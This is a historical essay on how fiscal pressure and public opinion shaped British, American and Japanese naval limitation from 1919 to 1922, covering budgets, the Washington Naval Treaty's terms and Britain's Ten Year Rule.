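# Fiscal pressure and naval limitation in Britain, the United States and Japan, 1919–1922

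## What were Britain, the United States and Japan building after 1918, and what did they agree to stop?

After the First World War, only Britain, the United States and Japan still had the shipyards and the ambition to build large battle fleets. Each planned or ordered new battleships between 1919 and 1921, and in each country ministers or legislators balked at the price. They agreed to stop at the Washington Conference, which met from November 1921 to February 1922, and on 6 February they signed the Five-Power Treaty, also known as the Washington Naval Treaty, with France and Italy. The signatories gave up dozens of existing ships, abandoned many more that were half built, and promised to start almost no new ones for ten years. One explanation for their choice is financial pressure, and another is the public's revulsion against war.

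### Capital ships

A capital ship was a battleship or a battlecruiser, the largest and most expensive types of warship of the period. Battleships had heavy guns and thick armour, while battlecruisers had guns of similar size but gave up some armour for speed. By 1921 the most important capital ships were dreadnoughts, named after HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 whose main guns were all of one large calibre, which made earlier designs second-rate.

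Capital ships were expensive to build and support. At the opening of the Washington Conference, President Warren Harding and his Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, put American spending on fifteen unfinished ships at more than $330 million, or about $22 million each (Harding and Hughes, 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*). A battle fleet also needed cruisers to scout for it and destroyers to screen it, as well as docks and crews. In Britain, the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, told the Geddes Committee, formally the Committee on National Expenditure (1921), that the size of the war fleet was the "dominating factor" in how many officers and men it employed. The committee advised that any cut in capital ships should bring a proportionate cut in light cruisers, torpedo craft and submarines. Four new capital ships accounted for £11.8 million of the roughly £14.6 million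 allowed for all new construction in the Navy's provisional budget for 1922–23.

Warships lost their value quickly. A ship whose guns outranged the enemy's could hit before the enemy could reply, and a faster ship could choose the distance at which to fight, so a navy could not make up for dated designs by keeping more of them. Designs changed sharply after the battle of Jutland on 31 May and 1 June 1916, when three British battlecruisers blew up fighting the German fleet. HMS *Hood*, which joined the British fleet in 1920, displaced 41,200 tons, compared with 22,500 for the pre-war British battleship HMS *Thunderer*. As the Committee on National Expenditure understood naval opinion, no amount of upkeep would make the older vessels "a match for the post-Jutland ships eight years hence". Once one navy laid down ships of the new kind, its rivals had to build them too or let their existing fleets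 lose value.

### The fleets of 1921

The committee counted 30 capital ships in the British war fleet, against 20 American and 10 Japanese ships of the dreadnought type. Only 13 of the 22 battleships in the British total had full crews, and the other nine were in reserve. The Admiralty was following the One-Power Standard, the policy of keeping a navy strong enough to face any one other naval power. The committee thought the Admiralty was interpreting this standard generously.

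In August 1916 the US Congress authorised a naval building programme centred on ten battleships and six battlecruisers. When the United States entered the war in April 1917, its navy put most of this work aside and built destroyers and other craft to fight submarines. Most work on the big ships therefore took place after the Armistice, when the German fleet they might have faced no longer existed. By November 1921 the Americans had finished one of the sixteen, a battleship, and some of the others were more than 80 per cent complete.

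Japan planned an eight-eight fleet of eight modern battleships and eight modern battlecruisers. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Japanese naval planners wanted sixteen ships as powerful as the American ones to deter the United States from sending a fleet across the Pacific. The list of ships that Hughes read out in November 1921 shows the *Nagato* in service, the *Mutsu* afloat, four more ships under construction and two for which the yards had collected material. Work on the remaining eight had not begun. Even so, naval spending already took almost a third of Japan's national budget.

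Britain had laid down no capital ship since the war. In 1921 it awarded contracts for four, which the Americans called "new Hoods", but suspended them when the conference opened.

| | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought-type ships, 1921 (Committee on National Expenditure) | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| New ships building or on order, November 1921 (Harding and Hughes) | 4 | 15 | 7 |
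| Further ships planned but not begun (Harding and Hughes) | – | – | 8 |

The seven Japanese ships include the *Mutsu*, which Japan regarded as finished. If all three countries had completed everything, the United States and Japan would each have had sixteen ships of the newest generation and Britain five. The new ships that the Americans and Japanese were building averaged about 41,000 tons and the four British ones 43,000, so each navy was preparing to build squadrons of ships as large as the *Hood*.

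### How each country voted the money

Each year the British Admiralty asked Parliament for money in the Navy Estimates, which covered a financial year starting on 1 April. Members of Parliament approved the request under numbered heads, such as Vote A for the number of men and Vote 1 for their pay. The main bargaining took place before the Estimates reached Parliament. Treasury officials told the Committee on National Expenditure that, before the war, the Chancellor of the Exchequer and the minister for the Navy negotiated changes to the previous year's figure, and the minister then told his department how much it could have. This Treasury control, the finance ministry's power to limit other departments' spending, lapsed during the war, when the government accepted the admirals' own statement of their needs. Afterwards Treasury officials could only criticise details, with poor data and too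 little time. The committee wanted ministers to set the sum first again. The provisional Navy Estimates for 1922–23 were £81.2 million, compared with £51.6 million for 1914–15.

An American president could propose ships, but Congress decided whether to pay for them. *Building a Navy 'Second to None'* (Beiriger, 2017) describes how Congress changed the 1916 programme. Woodrow Wilson asked for a five-year plan costing about $500 million. After months of hearings, the House naval committee proposed a one-year bill for $241.5 million, with five battlecruisers and no battleships, which the House passed by 363 votes to 4. The Senate's committee then replaced almost the whole text. Its version restored all ten battleships and six battlecruisers, shortened the schedule to three years, and provided some $317 million for the first year, with an estimated $488 million to follow. Congress had never before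 made a three-year naval commitment of this kind. The remaining instalments still needed new appropriation bills, so a later Congress could withhold money from a programme that an earlier one had approved.

In Japan the cabinet drew up the budget, and the Diet, the national parliament, had to consent to it every year. The constitution of 1889 weakened that power by letting the government reuse the previous year's budget if the Diet refused a new one. But the previous year's budget could not pay for a fleet that grew every year, so the navy needed the Diet's consent to expand. The Diet could also approve continuing expenditure over several years, which suited ships that took that long to build. The navy minister, an admiral, argued for the navy's share in cabinet before the Diet saw the figures.

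In 1921 a pound bought about $3.85 on average and a yen about 48 cents, so a pound was worth about eight yen. Conversions are approximate because sterling's value changed a good deal during the year. At these rates, the $330 million that the Americans had spent on unfinished ships came to around £86 million or ¥690 million. The Royal Navy expected its total spending in 1922–23 to be about the same.

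### What the powers agreed

Hughes surprised the delegates on 12 November 1921 by naming the ships he wanted each navy to give up. He offered to scrap all fifteen American ships under construction and fifteen older battleships, and asked Britain and Japan for comparable cuts. The Spectator (1921), a British weekly, put the total at 66 ships, which excludes the four suspended British ships and the eight that Japan had not begun.

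The proposed ratio of 5:5:3 between the American, British and Japanese fleets was based on the ships each country already had, with credit for work done on unfinished ones, rather than on any estimate of what each country needed. In a U.S. State Department telegram of November 1921, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, Hughes argued that the only alternatives were to go on competing or to stop where they were. He added that Japan's existing strength was closer to five ships for every ten American ones than to the six it was being offered. Japanese planners wanted at least 70 per cent of American strength. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, accepted 60 per cent once Britain and the United States had agreed not to strengthen their bases in the western Pacific. According to The National Interest, Hughes thought this a minor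 concession, since Congress would never have paid for major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime.

Japan also refused to scrap the *Mutsu* and gave up the much older *Settsu* instead. The number of ships stayed the same, but Hughes explained in an official statement, carried in the Press Association's *Smaller Navies* in December 1921, that Japan would now have two post-Jutland ships and that the difference in efficiency was considerable. The United States therefore kept two nearly finished battleships that it had offered to scrap, and Britain, which had only the *Hood* in that class, obtained the right to build two new ones. The conference had met to end construction, but it had to permit some because the newest ships were worth so much more than the rest.

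*Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States, gives the final terms. Britain could keep 22 named capital ships for the time being, the United States 18 and Japan 10. The three powers had to dispose of all others, built or building, apart from those in the *Mutsu* bargain. As ships wore out, Britain and the United States could each replace them up to a total of 525,000 tons, Japan up to 315,000, and France and Italy up to 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. Apart from the two British ships and some French and Italian replacements, no country could lay down a capital ship before 12 November 1931.

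The scrapping rules were hard to evade. Within six months after the treaty came into force, the owner of a condemned ship had to remove its guns, ammunition and fire-control instruments, and either its side armour and conning tower or its engines. Within eighteen months, the owner had to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target. The only exception allowed each country to convert two condemned ships into aircraft carriers, and the stated reason was "to effect economy".

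Limits on other types of ship fared worse in the negotiations, as a comparison of Hughes's opening offer with the treaty shows.

| Total tonnage for Britain / United States / Japan | American proposal, November 1921 | Treaty, February 1922 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 500,000 / 500,000 / 300,000 | 525,000 / 525,000 / 315,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 80,000 / 80,000 / 48,000 | 135,000 / 135,000 / 81,000 |
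| Cruisers, flotilla leaders and destroyers | 450,000 / 450,000 / 270,000 | no limit |
| Submarines | 90,000 / 90,000 / 54,000 | no limit |

A new cruiser could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches, but a country could build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as it could pay for. The treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936, and any signatory could end it after that by giving two years' notice.

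### From the Armistice to the treaty

- **11 November 1918:** The Armistice ends the fighting, and the Royal Navy interns the German fleet at Scapa Flow in Scotland.
- **21 June 1919:** German crews scuttle most of that fleet, as Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, recount.
- **August 1919:** The British Cabinet adopts the Ten Year Rule, the instruction to plan spending on the assumption of no great war for ten years.
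- **December 1920:** Senator William Borah of Idaho proposes an agreed cut in American, British and Japanese naval building, the Borah resolution. In London the prime minister, David Lloyd George, holds high-level talks on how to meet the American challenge.
- **May 1921:** The British Treasury tells departments to cut their ordinary spending from £603 million to £490 million for 1922–23.
- **8 July 1921:** The United States sounds out Britain, France, Italy and Japan about a conference, a date recorded in the American delegates' report, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*.
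- **August 1921:** The British government appoints the Geddes Committee.
- **12 November 1921:** The Washington Conference opens with Hughes's proposal.
- **December 1921:** The three main powers settle the capital-ship terms, and the Geddes Committee's interim report goes to the Cabinet.
- **6 February 1922:** The five powers sign the treaty. They complete its ratification on 17 August 1923.

### Two explanations

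In the treaty's opening lines, the signatories said they wished to help maintain peace and "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament". Harding had also appealed to both motives. He spoke of a war-weary world and its conscience, then added that if finer sentiments were not enough, "the cold, hard facts of excessive cost" would urge the powers to disarm. Such statements are not enough to determine which motive led to the agreement.

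The fiscal explanation is that governments accepted naval limits mainly to save money. If this is right, finance ministries and legislatures should have been attacking naval budgets before anyone called a conference, and most strongly where debt and the slump of 1920–21 had strained public finances most. Japan should have wanted an agreement even though it had suffered far less in the war than Britain. Ministers should have discussed cost in private as well as in public. The restraint should also have weakened once public finances improved or a government decided warships were worth the money.

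According to the moral explanation, governments accepted limits mainly because the war had turned the public against armaments. If so, the pressure for limits should have been strongest where losses had been heaviest, and should have come more from voters, churches and peace societies than from treasuries. The public should have been angry about armies and submarines as well as battleships, since submarines had sunk passenger liners and battleships had not. The restraint should also have outlasted the slump.

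The powers agreed to stop building capital ships but not cheaper vessels. This fits the fiscal explanation better, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Hughes's naval experts had advised him that capital-ship tonnage was a fair measure of a whole navy's strength, so these ships were the obvious thing to count whatever the motive. The two explanations also overlap, because taxpayers could resent a battleship both for its cost and for its purpose. The order of events makes them easier to distinguish, since a treasury that was already cutting the fleet in 1919 or 1920 did not need a peace conference to prompt it.

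## Could the three governments have paid for a new naval race?

In 1921 Britain and the United States had enough revenue to pay for the capital ships they had on order. Japan could have finished its ships only by giving them a far larger share of its budget. Leaders in all three countries complained that a naval race would cost too much, and many historians have concluded that Britain, at least, had no money left. Whether they are right depends on the state of each treasury after the war, how many ships a race would have required, and what it means for a government to be unable to afford something.

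### The three treasuries after the war

Britain's national debt rose from about £650 million before the war to more than £7,800 million in March 1920, and interest on it took some two-fifths of tax revenue. The League of Nations' *Brussels Financial Conference 1920* (1922), a review of government finances two years after the conference, gives Britain's foreign debt in March 1922 as about £1,090 million, mostly owed to the United States. This figure understates the burden because the League converted dollar debts at the pre-war exchange rate. Paying off $100 million took £20.5 million at that rate, but £26 million at the average rate of 1921. Unpaid interest on the American debt had reached $509 million by March 1922. Britain had also lent large sums to its wartime allies, but it could not count on repayment.

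The United States owed about $880 million before it entered the war and $25.5 billion in June 1919. It had borrowed the money from its own citizens and had in turn lent about $10 billion to the Allied governments. By June 1922 it had paid off $2.5 billion of its debt.

Japan fought a much cheaper war. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the government paid most of the cost out of an existing Treasury surplus, the extra tax revenue of a wartime boom, and a tax of 15 to 20 per cent on excess profits. It began to issue war bonds only during its intervention in the Russian Civil War, which started in August 1918. In the financial year 1919–20 the general budget still had a surplus of ¥636 million, equal to more than half of government spending.

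After the crash of 1920, Japanese tax revenue levelled off while Hara Takashi's cabinet continued to expand public spending. The national debt rose by a third between March 1919 and March 1922. The League of Nations attributed almost all of the increase to capital spending, such as railways, but that is probably too generous. The government kept the costs of its Siberian campaign in a special account outside the general budget, and from 1919 it sold war bonds with a face value of ¥463 million to cover them.

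| | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt before the war | £650 million | $880 million | Included large foreign loans from the war of 1904–05 |
| Debt in 1919 (League of Nations) | £7,481 million | $25,482 million | ¥3,062 million |
| Debt in 1922 (League of Nations) | £7,721 million | $22,964 million | ¥4,077 million |
| Central government revenue, 1921–22 | £1,125 million | $4,109 million | ¥1,239 million (ordinary revenue, estimate) |
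| Revenue per head | £24 | £10 | £3 |
| Interest on the debt | About two-fifths of tax revenue | About a quarter of revenue | About 15% of ordinary revenue |
| Foreign lending and borrowing | Owed £1,090 million, mostly to the United States | Had lent about $10 billion | Owed ¥1,359 million |
| Output in 1921 | Fell 9.7% | Fell (estimates vary) | Fell more than 8% |

The American and Japanese interest figures are estimates based on rates of 4¼ per cent for the United States, the rate on most of its war bonds, and 5 per cent for Japan, the rate on its war bonds. Revenue per head is calculated from the 1920 and 1921 censuses.

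At the 1921 exchange rate, British revenue came to $4.3 billion, slightly more than the American federal government collected from over twice as many people. Americans also paid state and city taxes, but their incomes were higher. The United States therefore had more room to raise taxes. Japan's ordinary revenue was worth about $600 million, a seventh of what either Britain or the United States raised, and it came from a much poorer population.

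The National Interest gives estimates of falling output in Britain and Japan. Revenue in the two richer countries, Britain and the United States, fell faster than those estimates of output. Britain collected £1,426 million in 1920–21 and £1,125 million in 1921–22, and the government expected only £911 million in 1922–23. American federal revenue fell by 27 per cent between 1920–21 and 1921–22. The Japanese government planned for higher ordinary revenue in 1921–22 but balanced its budget only by drawing on ¥214 million left over from the year before.

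In 1920–21 the British government collected £231 million more than it spent, and it had a smaller surplus the following year. In the League's survey, only Britain and the United States had any considerable surplus with which to reduce their debts. "Exhaustion" is nevertheless a common explanation for Britain's behaviour. The budget figures contradict two examples quoted in Gamble's *Decline of the Dreadnought* (1993): Raymond Buell's 1922 description of British finances as in "a state of semianarchy", and James Stokesbury's 1983 claim that "the treasury was empty".

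"Exhaustion" describes the British economy better than the British Treasury. R. H. Brand, a British delegate at Brussels, said that the war had cost Great Britain a sixth of its accumulated wealth (The Spectator, 1920). The word does not describe the United States at all, nor does it describe Japan, whose trouble began when the wartime boom ended and government spending kept rising. An account from the U.S. Naval Institute similarly distinguishes the exhausted European powers from the two rising ones, though it adds that strikes, shortages and recessions troubled them all.

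### Gamble's calculation

Gamble accepts that the war weakened British finances, but he doubts that Britain was unable to match the American programme. He starts from an Admiralty memorandum of November 1920. The First Sea Lord, the professional head of the Royal Navy, had estimated that four new capital ships would keep it roughly equal to the American fleet. They would have cost about £38 million, or a little under £13 million a year over three years of construction. The Navy Estimates for 1920–21 exceeded £84 million, and the whole budget £1,400 million. The ships would therefore have taken about 15 per cent of naval spending a year and less than 1 per cent of the budget.

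Gamble adds that the Admiralty could have recovered some of the money by retiring older ships and putting more of the fleet into reserve. He concludes that naval competition was "unwelcome rather than impossible", and that financial pressure was one of several reasons Britain went to Washington.

Other evidence supports the annual figure. Leo Amery, a junior minister at the Admiralty, told the House of Commons in May 1921 that the ships would take about three years from the signing of the contract (Hansard, 1921). He declined to publish their estimated cost before the Admiralty had accepted tenders. The Navy's provisional budget for 1922–23 set aside £11.8 million for the four ships, close to Gamble's figure. When the Cabinet authorised the ships in 1921, the Admiralty also agreed to reduce its capital ships in full commission from twenty to sixteen, the kind of saving Gamble describes.

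But Gamble compares the cost with revenue from an unusually good year. His £1,400 million is roughly what the government collected in 1920–21, when it spent only £1,195 million. Most of the bills for the ships would have come due between 1921 and 1924, after revenue had fallen. An annual cost of £12.7 million would still have been only 1.4 per cent of the revenue expected in 1922–23, but the government had much less to spare. The 1920–21 surplus could have paid for all four ships six times over. The surplus expected for 1922–23 was £0.6 million, enough for less than three weeks' work on them, and the government reached even that figure by suspending its regular payments to reduce the debt.

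### From four ships to a race

Four ships would have answered only the existing American programme, and would still have left Britain with five ships of the newest generation to the United States' sixteen. The First Sea Lord's estimate of rough equality therefore depended on Britain's many older ships, which were quickly losing their value.

To match the Americans in new ships alone, Britain would have needed eleven more. At £9.5 million each, the average price in Gamble's calculation, these would have added about £105 million, bringing the cost of all fifteen to about £143 million. That is £24 million a year over six years, or 2.6 per cent of the revenue expected in 1922–23. Over three years it is £48 million a year, more than half of the Navy's provisional budget. Britain could have raised this money, but not by moving funds around within the existing Navy Estimates.

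The United States could also have replied by ordering more ships. In late 1918 Woodrow Wilson's administration announced a second large building programme. According to Gamble, it dropped the plan at the Paris Peace Conference in exchange for British support for the League of Nations. The 1916 programme continued. In February 1921 the House of Representatives passed a bill with money for it, as the Otago Daily Times' *Naval Armaments* (1921) reported. British ministers took the danger of a reply seriously and called their four ships replacements, Gamble notes, to avoid "providing ammunition to the 'Big Navy School' in America".

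If a capital ship cost both countries about $37 million, one more would have taken 0.9 per cent of a year's federal revenue in the United States and 0.8 per cent of a year's revenue in Britain. But the American surplus in 1921–22, before debt repayments, was $737 million, enough for twenty ships, while the equivalent British surplus was £69 million, enough for seven. In a long race Britain would have had to raise taxes, borrow or cut other spending much sooner than the United States.

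The price of a ship was also only part of its cost. The Navy's provisional budget for 1922–23 included about £67 million for everything other than new construction, more than four and a half times the amount for new ships. Much of this spending did not depend on whether Britain built the new ships, and they could have taken over the crews of old ones. But they were to be at least twice the size of many pre-war battleships, so they would have needed more fuel and larger docks. If Britain had also kept its old ships in service to keep up its numbers, it would have needed crews for both.

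Gamble's conclusion is therefore convincing for four ships but less so for an open-ended race, whose cost nobody in London could have calculated in advance. The British government, as quoted by The National Interest, feared falling behind unless it accepted "overwhelming expenditure". That was an exaggeration if ministers meant the ships they ordered in 1921, but a reasonable description of what might follow if the Americans matched each new British squadron.

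### The American and Japanese bills

By November 1921 the United States had spent $330 million on its fifteen unfinished ships. Finishing them would have cost another $220 million, assuming the total cost of each was about the same as that of a new British ship.

This estimate may be too low. Two of the battlecruisers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, were only about one-third built when the Navy converted them into aircraft carriers. If the $330 million had paid for only a third of the work on all fifteen ships, the remaining two-thirds would have cost $660 million. The Senate Committee on Naval Affairs later recommended raising the limit on the two ships' cost from $34 million to $40 million each, but because they were converted, their final price is a poor guide to what a battlecruiser would have cost.

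Spread over three years, these estimates come to between $73 million and $220 million a year, or about 2 to 5 per cent of federal revenue in 1921–22. Even after that year's debt repayments, the government had a surplus of $314 million, which would have covered the higher figure. The Navy as a whole was not an especially heavy burden either. *United States Navy*, a cable printed in a New Zealand newspaper, reported that the House naval committee had approved $425 million for it, about 8 per cent of federal revenue in 1920–21.

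Japan's position was very different. After the *Nagato* and the *Mutsu*, the eight-eight fleet needed fourteen more ships, four of which were due in 1923, according to a written answer in Hansard (1921). At the British price, the fourteen would have cost £133 million, or roughly ¥1,060 million. Spread over six years, that is ¥177 million a year, about 14 per cent of Japan's ordinary revenue.

| | Britain | United States | Japan |
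|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | Four new ships | Fifteen to finish | Fourteen to build or finish |
| Estimated cost | £38 million | $220–660 million | ¥1,060 million |
| Years | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cost per year | £12.7 million | $73–220 million | ¥177 million |
| Share of revenue, 1921–22 | 1.1% | 1.8–5.4% | 14% |

The Japanese figure is the least certain. It does not account for work already done on the four ships due in 1923, and Japanese yards may have built more cheaply than British ones. But even at two-thirds of the British price, the programme would have taken more than 9 per cent of ordinary revenue every year, and it would have lasted twice as long as the other programmes.

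Some of this money was already in Japan's naval budget, but the government had little room to add more. The army and navy together took 49 per cent of the national budget in 1921–22, according to a Dutch naval report summarised in *Japanese preliminary defence budget (2022)*. Any further increase would have had to come from higher taxes, new loans or cuts to other spending.

### Three meanings of "cannot afford"

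People in 1921 used the same words for three different problems in paying for a fleet. A government may lack the steel, shipyards and skilled workers to build one, or the foreign currency to buy what it cannot make at home. It may have these resources but lack the credit to borrow money for them. Or it may be able to tax or borrow enough but be unwilling to do so, or to cut other spending instead.

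Britain and the United States had sufficient resources. Gamble points out that British shipbuilders had met the demands of the war and then competed successfully in the world market. The slump made labour and shipyard space easier to find, so a battleship would have displaced less civilian work in 1921 than in the boom of 1919. Japan had the yards to begin its programme, but its balance of payments was deteriorating, and any materials imported for new warships would have made it worse.

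Britain had more reason to worry about credit. In March 1922 it had about £1,020 million of floating debt, short-term borrowing that the Treasury had to keep renewing or replace with longer loans. Replacing short-term debt could be expensive. In April 1921 the government exchanged £164 million of war bonds for new stock with a face value of £266 million. The extra £102 million was a future obligation, not cash spent that year, but it indicates how much the Treasury was willing to promise to lengthen its debt.

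Britain's largest foreign creditor was the United States, its naval rival. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, feared that an arms race might lead the United States to demand harsh terms for repayment of the war debt, according to The National Interest. Japan had a similar problem, though the United States did not. The Japanese government was hoping for loans from Wall Street while its navy prepared for a possible war with the United States. It could still borrow at home, although at a discount. Its war bonds raised ¥441 million for a face value of ¥463 million, and the Bank of Japan bought ¥50 million of them.

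There is no way to know how much more investors would have lent Britain for warships. According to the League, Britain had not borrowed for new spending since 1920. It was instead paying off debt, which fell by £253 million between March 1920 and March 1921, enough to buy twenty-six capital ships at Gamble's price. Between 1919 and 1922 the United States reduced its debt by almost four times the cost of finishing its fifteen ships, even on the higher estimate. Both governments had the money for warships but chose to repay debt with it.

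The British Treasury was also reluctant to raise more revenue. In July 1919 the Chancellor, Austen Chamberlain, drew what one official called "a most lurid picture of the country's financial position", as *The times make everything extremely difficult (1995)* records. Yet the following year both the Treasury and the Bank of England opposed a special levy on wealth gained during the war, which suggests that officials thought some ways of paying off the debt were worse than the debt itself.

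Japanese and American critics of naval spending wanted the money spent on other things. Takahashi Korekiyo, the finance minister who became prime minister in November 1921, preferred to spend on infrastructure and education. The National Interest quotes him as saying, "We must be frugal where we can be frugal." The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* reports that some Americans thought the money for capital ships would be better spent on projects at home. These arguments were about priorities and are not evidence that either government was unable to pay.

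A government's willingness to pay for ships also depends on how useful it thinks they are. Gamble's main explanation for the British decision is that the Cabinet had lost confidence in the battleship. Lloyd George thought that the age of the capital ship was over and distrusted the admirals' advice. If he was right, £38 million was a lot to spend on four ships of doubtful use, even if it was a small part of the national budget. This explanation weakens the claim that Britain was too poor to compete, but fiscal pressure could still have mattered, because ministers who doubted the value of battleships were more likely to act on those doubts when money was short.

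### The balanced-budget doctrine

Most finance officials of the period believed that a government should pay its regular costs out of taxes. The delegates at Brussels formally recommended this in September 1920, declaring that a country that accepted deficits was on "the slippery path which leads to general ruin". They advised governments to stop borrowing for ordinary spending and limit it to what ordinary revenue could cover. They also advised them to abandon unproductive spending outside the ordinary budget, keep even productive investments as low as possible, and reduce spending on armaments as far as national security allowed.

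These rules made a new fleet hard to finance. Unlike a railway, a battleship could not earn money to repay a loan. If ministers counted warships as a regular cost, they had to pay for them out of taxes. If they counted them as exceptional, the government still should not borrow to build them, because they were unproductive. The only acceptable ways to pay were to raise taxes or cut other spending.

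When revenue fell in the slump, the balanced-budget doctrine required spending to fall too, but interest on the debt stayed much the same. Falling prices increased its real cost, because the government owed a fixed number of pounds. The cuts therefore had to come mostly from the departments. The British Treasury wanted to hold their ordinary spending to £490 million in 1922–23. The four new ships would cost £12.7 million a year, so keeping them within that limit meant saving the same amount elsewhere.

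As a result, naval spending looked much larger to ministers than it does in Gamble's comparison with the whole budget. The £81.2 million in the provisional Navy Estimates for 1922–23 was about 9 per cent of expected revenue, but 17 per cent of the Treasury's target for ordinary departmental spending. The American government had a similar problem. In his budget for 1923–24, President Warren Harding estimated that two-thirds of federal spending went on fixed charges such as interest, debt repayment and pensions, which left only about $1 billion for the government's normal operations. The navy cost several hundred million dollars, so it was an obvious place to look for savings.

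Governments could choose whether to follow the doctrine, and some did not. France borrowed heavily to rebuild its war-damaged regions, expecting Germany to repay the cost. Italy also continued to run deficits after the war. But the results were discouraging. Germany's floating debt more than doubled between March 1920 and September 1921, and the mark was losing value. Brand warned at Brussels that excessive spending would lead to further inflation and unduly high taxes. British officials had reason to fear inflation, although a few new battleships would hardly have left Britain with a budget like Germany's.

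The *New Statesman*, a left-wing British weekly, criticised the discussion in Brussels as platitudes from the middle of the nineteenth century, according to an article in Australian Times. The article traces the delegates' views to "Gladstonian liberalism", the belief in low taxes and balanced budgets associated with the Victorian prime minister William Gladstone. Another objection was practical, since cutting naval orders in a slump put shipyard workers out of a job when they were least likely to find another. Yet The National Interest notes that people at the time generally saw lower public spending as a way to revive the economy and prevent unrest.

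In Japan the doctrine and the lack of resources reinforced each other. The government was not borrowing to cover its general budget, so it could pay for a larger fleet only while revenue kept growing or the surpluses of the boom years lasted. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, had won approval for the eight-eight fleet, but he came to think that Japan could not sustain it. He complained that the country's wealth had not grown in proportion to its naval spending and that he was at his "wit's end". At Washington he overruled the objections of his naval officers. According to the historian Tadashi Nakatani, Katō told them that Japan needed the treaty for its finances as well as for good relations with the United States.

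## What did Britain's Ten Year Rule do to naval spending?

The Ten Year Rule had little direct effect on British naval spending before the Washington Conference. The Cabinet adopted the rule in August 1919 and also set a ceiling of £60 million a year for the navy, but the Navy Estimates for 1920–21, the first full year afterwards, came to more than £84 million. This was about half the previous year's figure, but most of the fall came from paying off wartime bills and sending wartime sailors home, which the Admiralty had begun months before the August decisions. Those decisions still matter to the history of naval limitation because ministers intended them partly as an opening offer to the United States.

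### The Admiralty's request for £171 million

Pressure on the naval budget began within two weeks of the Armistice. On 23 November 1918 Andrew Bonar Law, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, urged the Admiralty to cut unnecessary spending at once, as Gamble recounts. Within a month the Board of Admiralty, the ministers and admirals who ran the navy, learned that its unlimited wartime credit would end on 31 March 1919. The Board also needed the Treasury's approval to spend on new warships until Parliament had its new Estimates. In March 1919 the Admiralty cancelled three battlecruisers of the *Hood*'s class because the German fleet was no longer a threat, the shipyards needed the space for merchant ships, and the design dated from before Jutland.

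In June Walter Long, the First Lord of the Admiralty (the navy minister), asked the Cabinet for £171 million for 1919–20. This was more than three times the highest pre-war figure and about £22 million more than the Admiralty's March figure. Long explained that £75 million was for costs left over from the war that would not recur, and that pay increases the Cabinet had already approved accounted for another £45 million. That left £51 million, roughly what the navy had cost before the war.

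The Admiralty was planning to keep 22 capital ships in full commission and 19 in reserve although Germany no longer had a fleet to oppose them, so the request was less modest than Long's breakdown made it look. Long also gave a much lower figure for pay in public. He told the House of Commons on 24 July that the new rates would cost £10 million that year for the permanent navy (Hansard, 1919). The £45 million presumably included earlier increases and the wages of men awaiting discharge.

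Austen Chamberlain, who had replaced Bonar Law as Chancellor, attacked the request in July. He argued that only Japan and the United States had navies strong enough to threaten Britain, and that Britain had so many capital ships that it could safely move more of them into reserve. He wanted to cut the Estimates by £110 million, which would have left £61 million, almost exactly the ceiling that the Cabinet set a month later. But if Long was right that the £75 million was already committed, he could cut at most £96 million in 1919–20.

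Lloyd George was in Wales when these papers arrived, so Thomas Jones, an assistant secretary to the Cabinet, postponed the discussion. Jones sided with Chamberlain. He thought the real question was whether Britain, having beaten Germany, would now start building warships against America, and he believed the admirals had this in mind. Ministers let Long take the £171 million to Parliament, where he asked for only £60 million on account, an advance to keep the navy running. But by the end of July ministers were pressing him for "most drastic reductions", and the Admiralty set up its own committee to look for savings.

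### Hankey's memorandum

On 17 July, Maurice Hankey, the secretary to the Cabinet, finished a paper for Lloyd George called "Towards a National Policy". He began by arguing that Britain depended on imports and that the war had weakened its ability to pay for them. The armed services used men and money without producing anything to sell, so he thought the government should reduce them as far as national safety allowed.

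Hankey then considered whom Britain might have to fight. The only danger he saw in Europe was a combination of Germany and Russia, which he thought distant and preventable. Japan lacked the minerals and factories for a long war against a great power. The United States had both, and Hankey doubted that Britain could win a war against it, but he called such a war "almost unthinkable". He thought Britain should support the League of Nations, but he regarded it as an experiment too uncertain to rely on for defence.

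He thought Britain still had to take the American fleet into account, because he feared that if the Royal Navy became the weaker of the two, a hostile president might one day put "unbearable pressure" on Britain. He wanted the government to take every opportunity to persuade the United States to reduce its navy along with Britain's. As a first step, all the naval powers could agree to keep as few ships as possible in commission or immediate reserve. Until then, Britain should announce a fleet equal to the next two navies, excluding the American one, while privately making sure it did not fall behind the Americans.

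Hankey's plan was much less drastic than the treaty of 1922. Gamble points out that Hankey proposed laying ships up, not destroying them, so Britain could have brought its larger fleet back into service. He also did not explain what Britain should do if it had to choose between economy and naval supremacy. But he had connected the two policies that came together at Washington by arguing that Britain could more safely cut naval spending if the United States did the same. He made this case in a confidential paper that began with the balance of payments. One official's advice cannot establish why a government acted, but Lloyd George followed much of Hankey's advice within a month.

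### The decisions of August 1919

On 11 August Lloyd George met the Cabinet's Finance Committee, whose members included Bonar Law, Chamberlain and the Colonial Secretary, Lord Milner. Nobody from the Admiralty attended. The committee discussed stopping naval construction, reducing the number of ships in commission to the pre-war level or below, and approaching the United States about a similar reduction. It wanted the armed services to assume in their planning that there would be no great war within ten years, and to keep their combined Estimates to £135 million, with £60 million for the navy.

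The next day Long sent the Cabinet his own paper. He asked whether the navy was supposed to be superior to the American fleet or to any likely combination of enemies, and how long the navy could count on not fighting a great power. So the Admiralty also wanted a time limit, but as one part of a naval policy. The Finance Committee had already chosen the limit and attached a sum of money to it.

The full Cabinet met on 15 August and gave the navy four instructions:

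- In revising its Estimates, it was to assume that the Empire would "not be engaged in any great war during the next ten years".
- Its Estimates were not to exceed £60 million.
- It was not to begin any new construction.
- It was not to change the pre-war standard for the size of the fleet without the Cabinet's permission.

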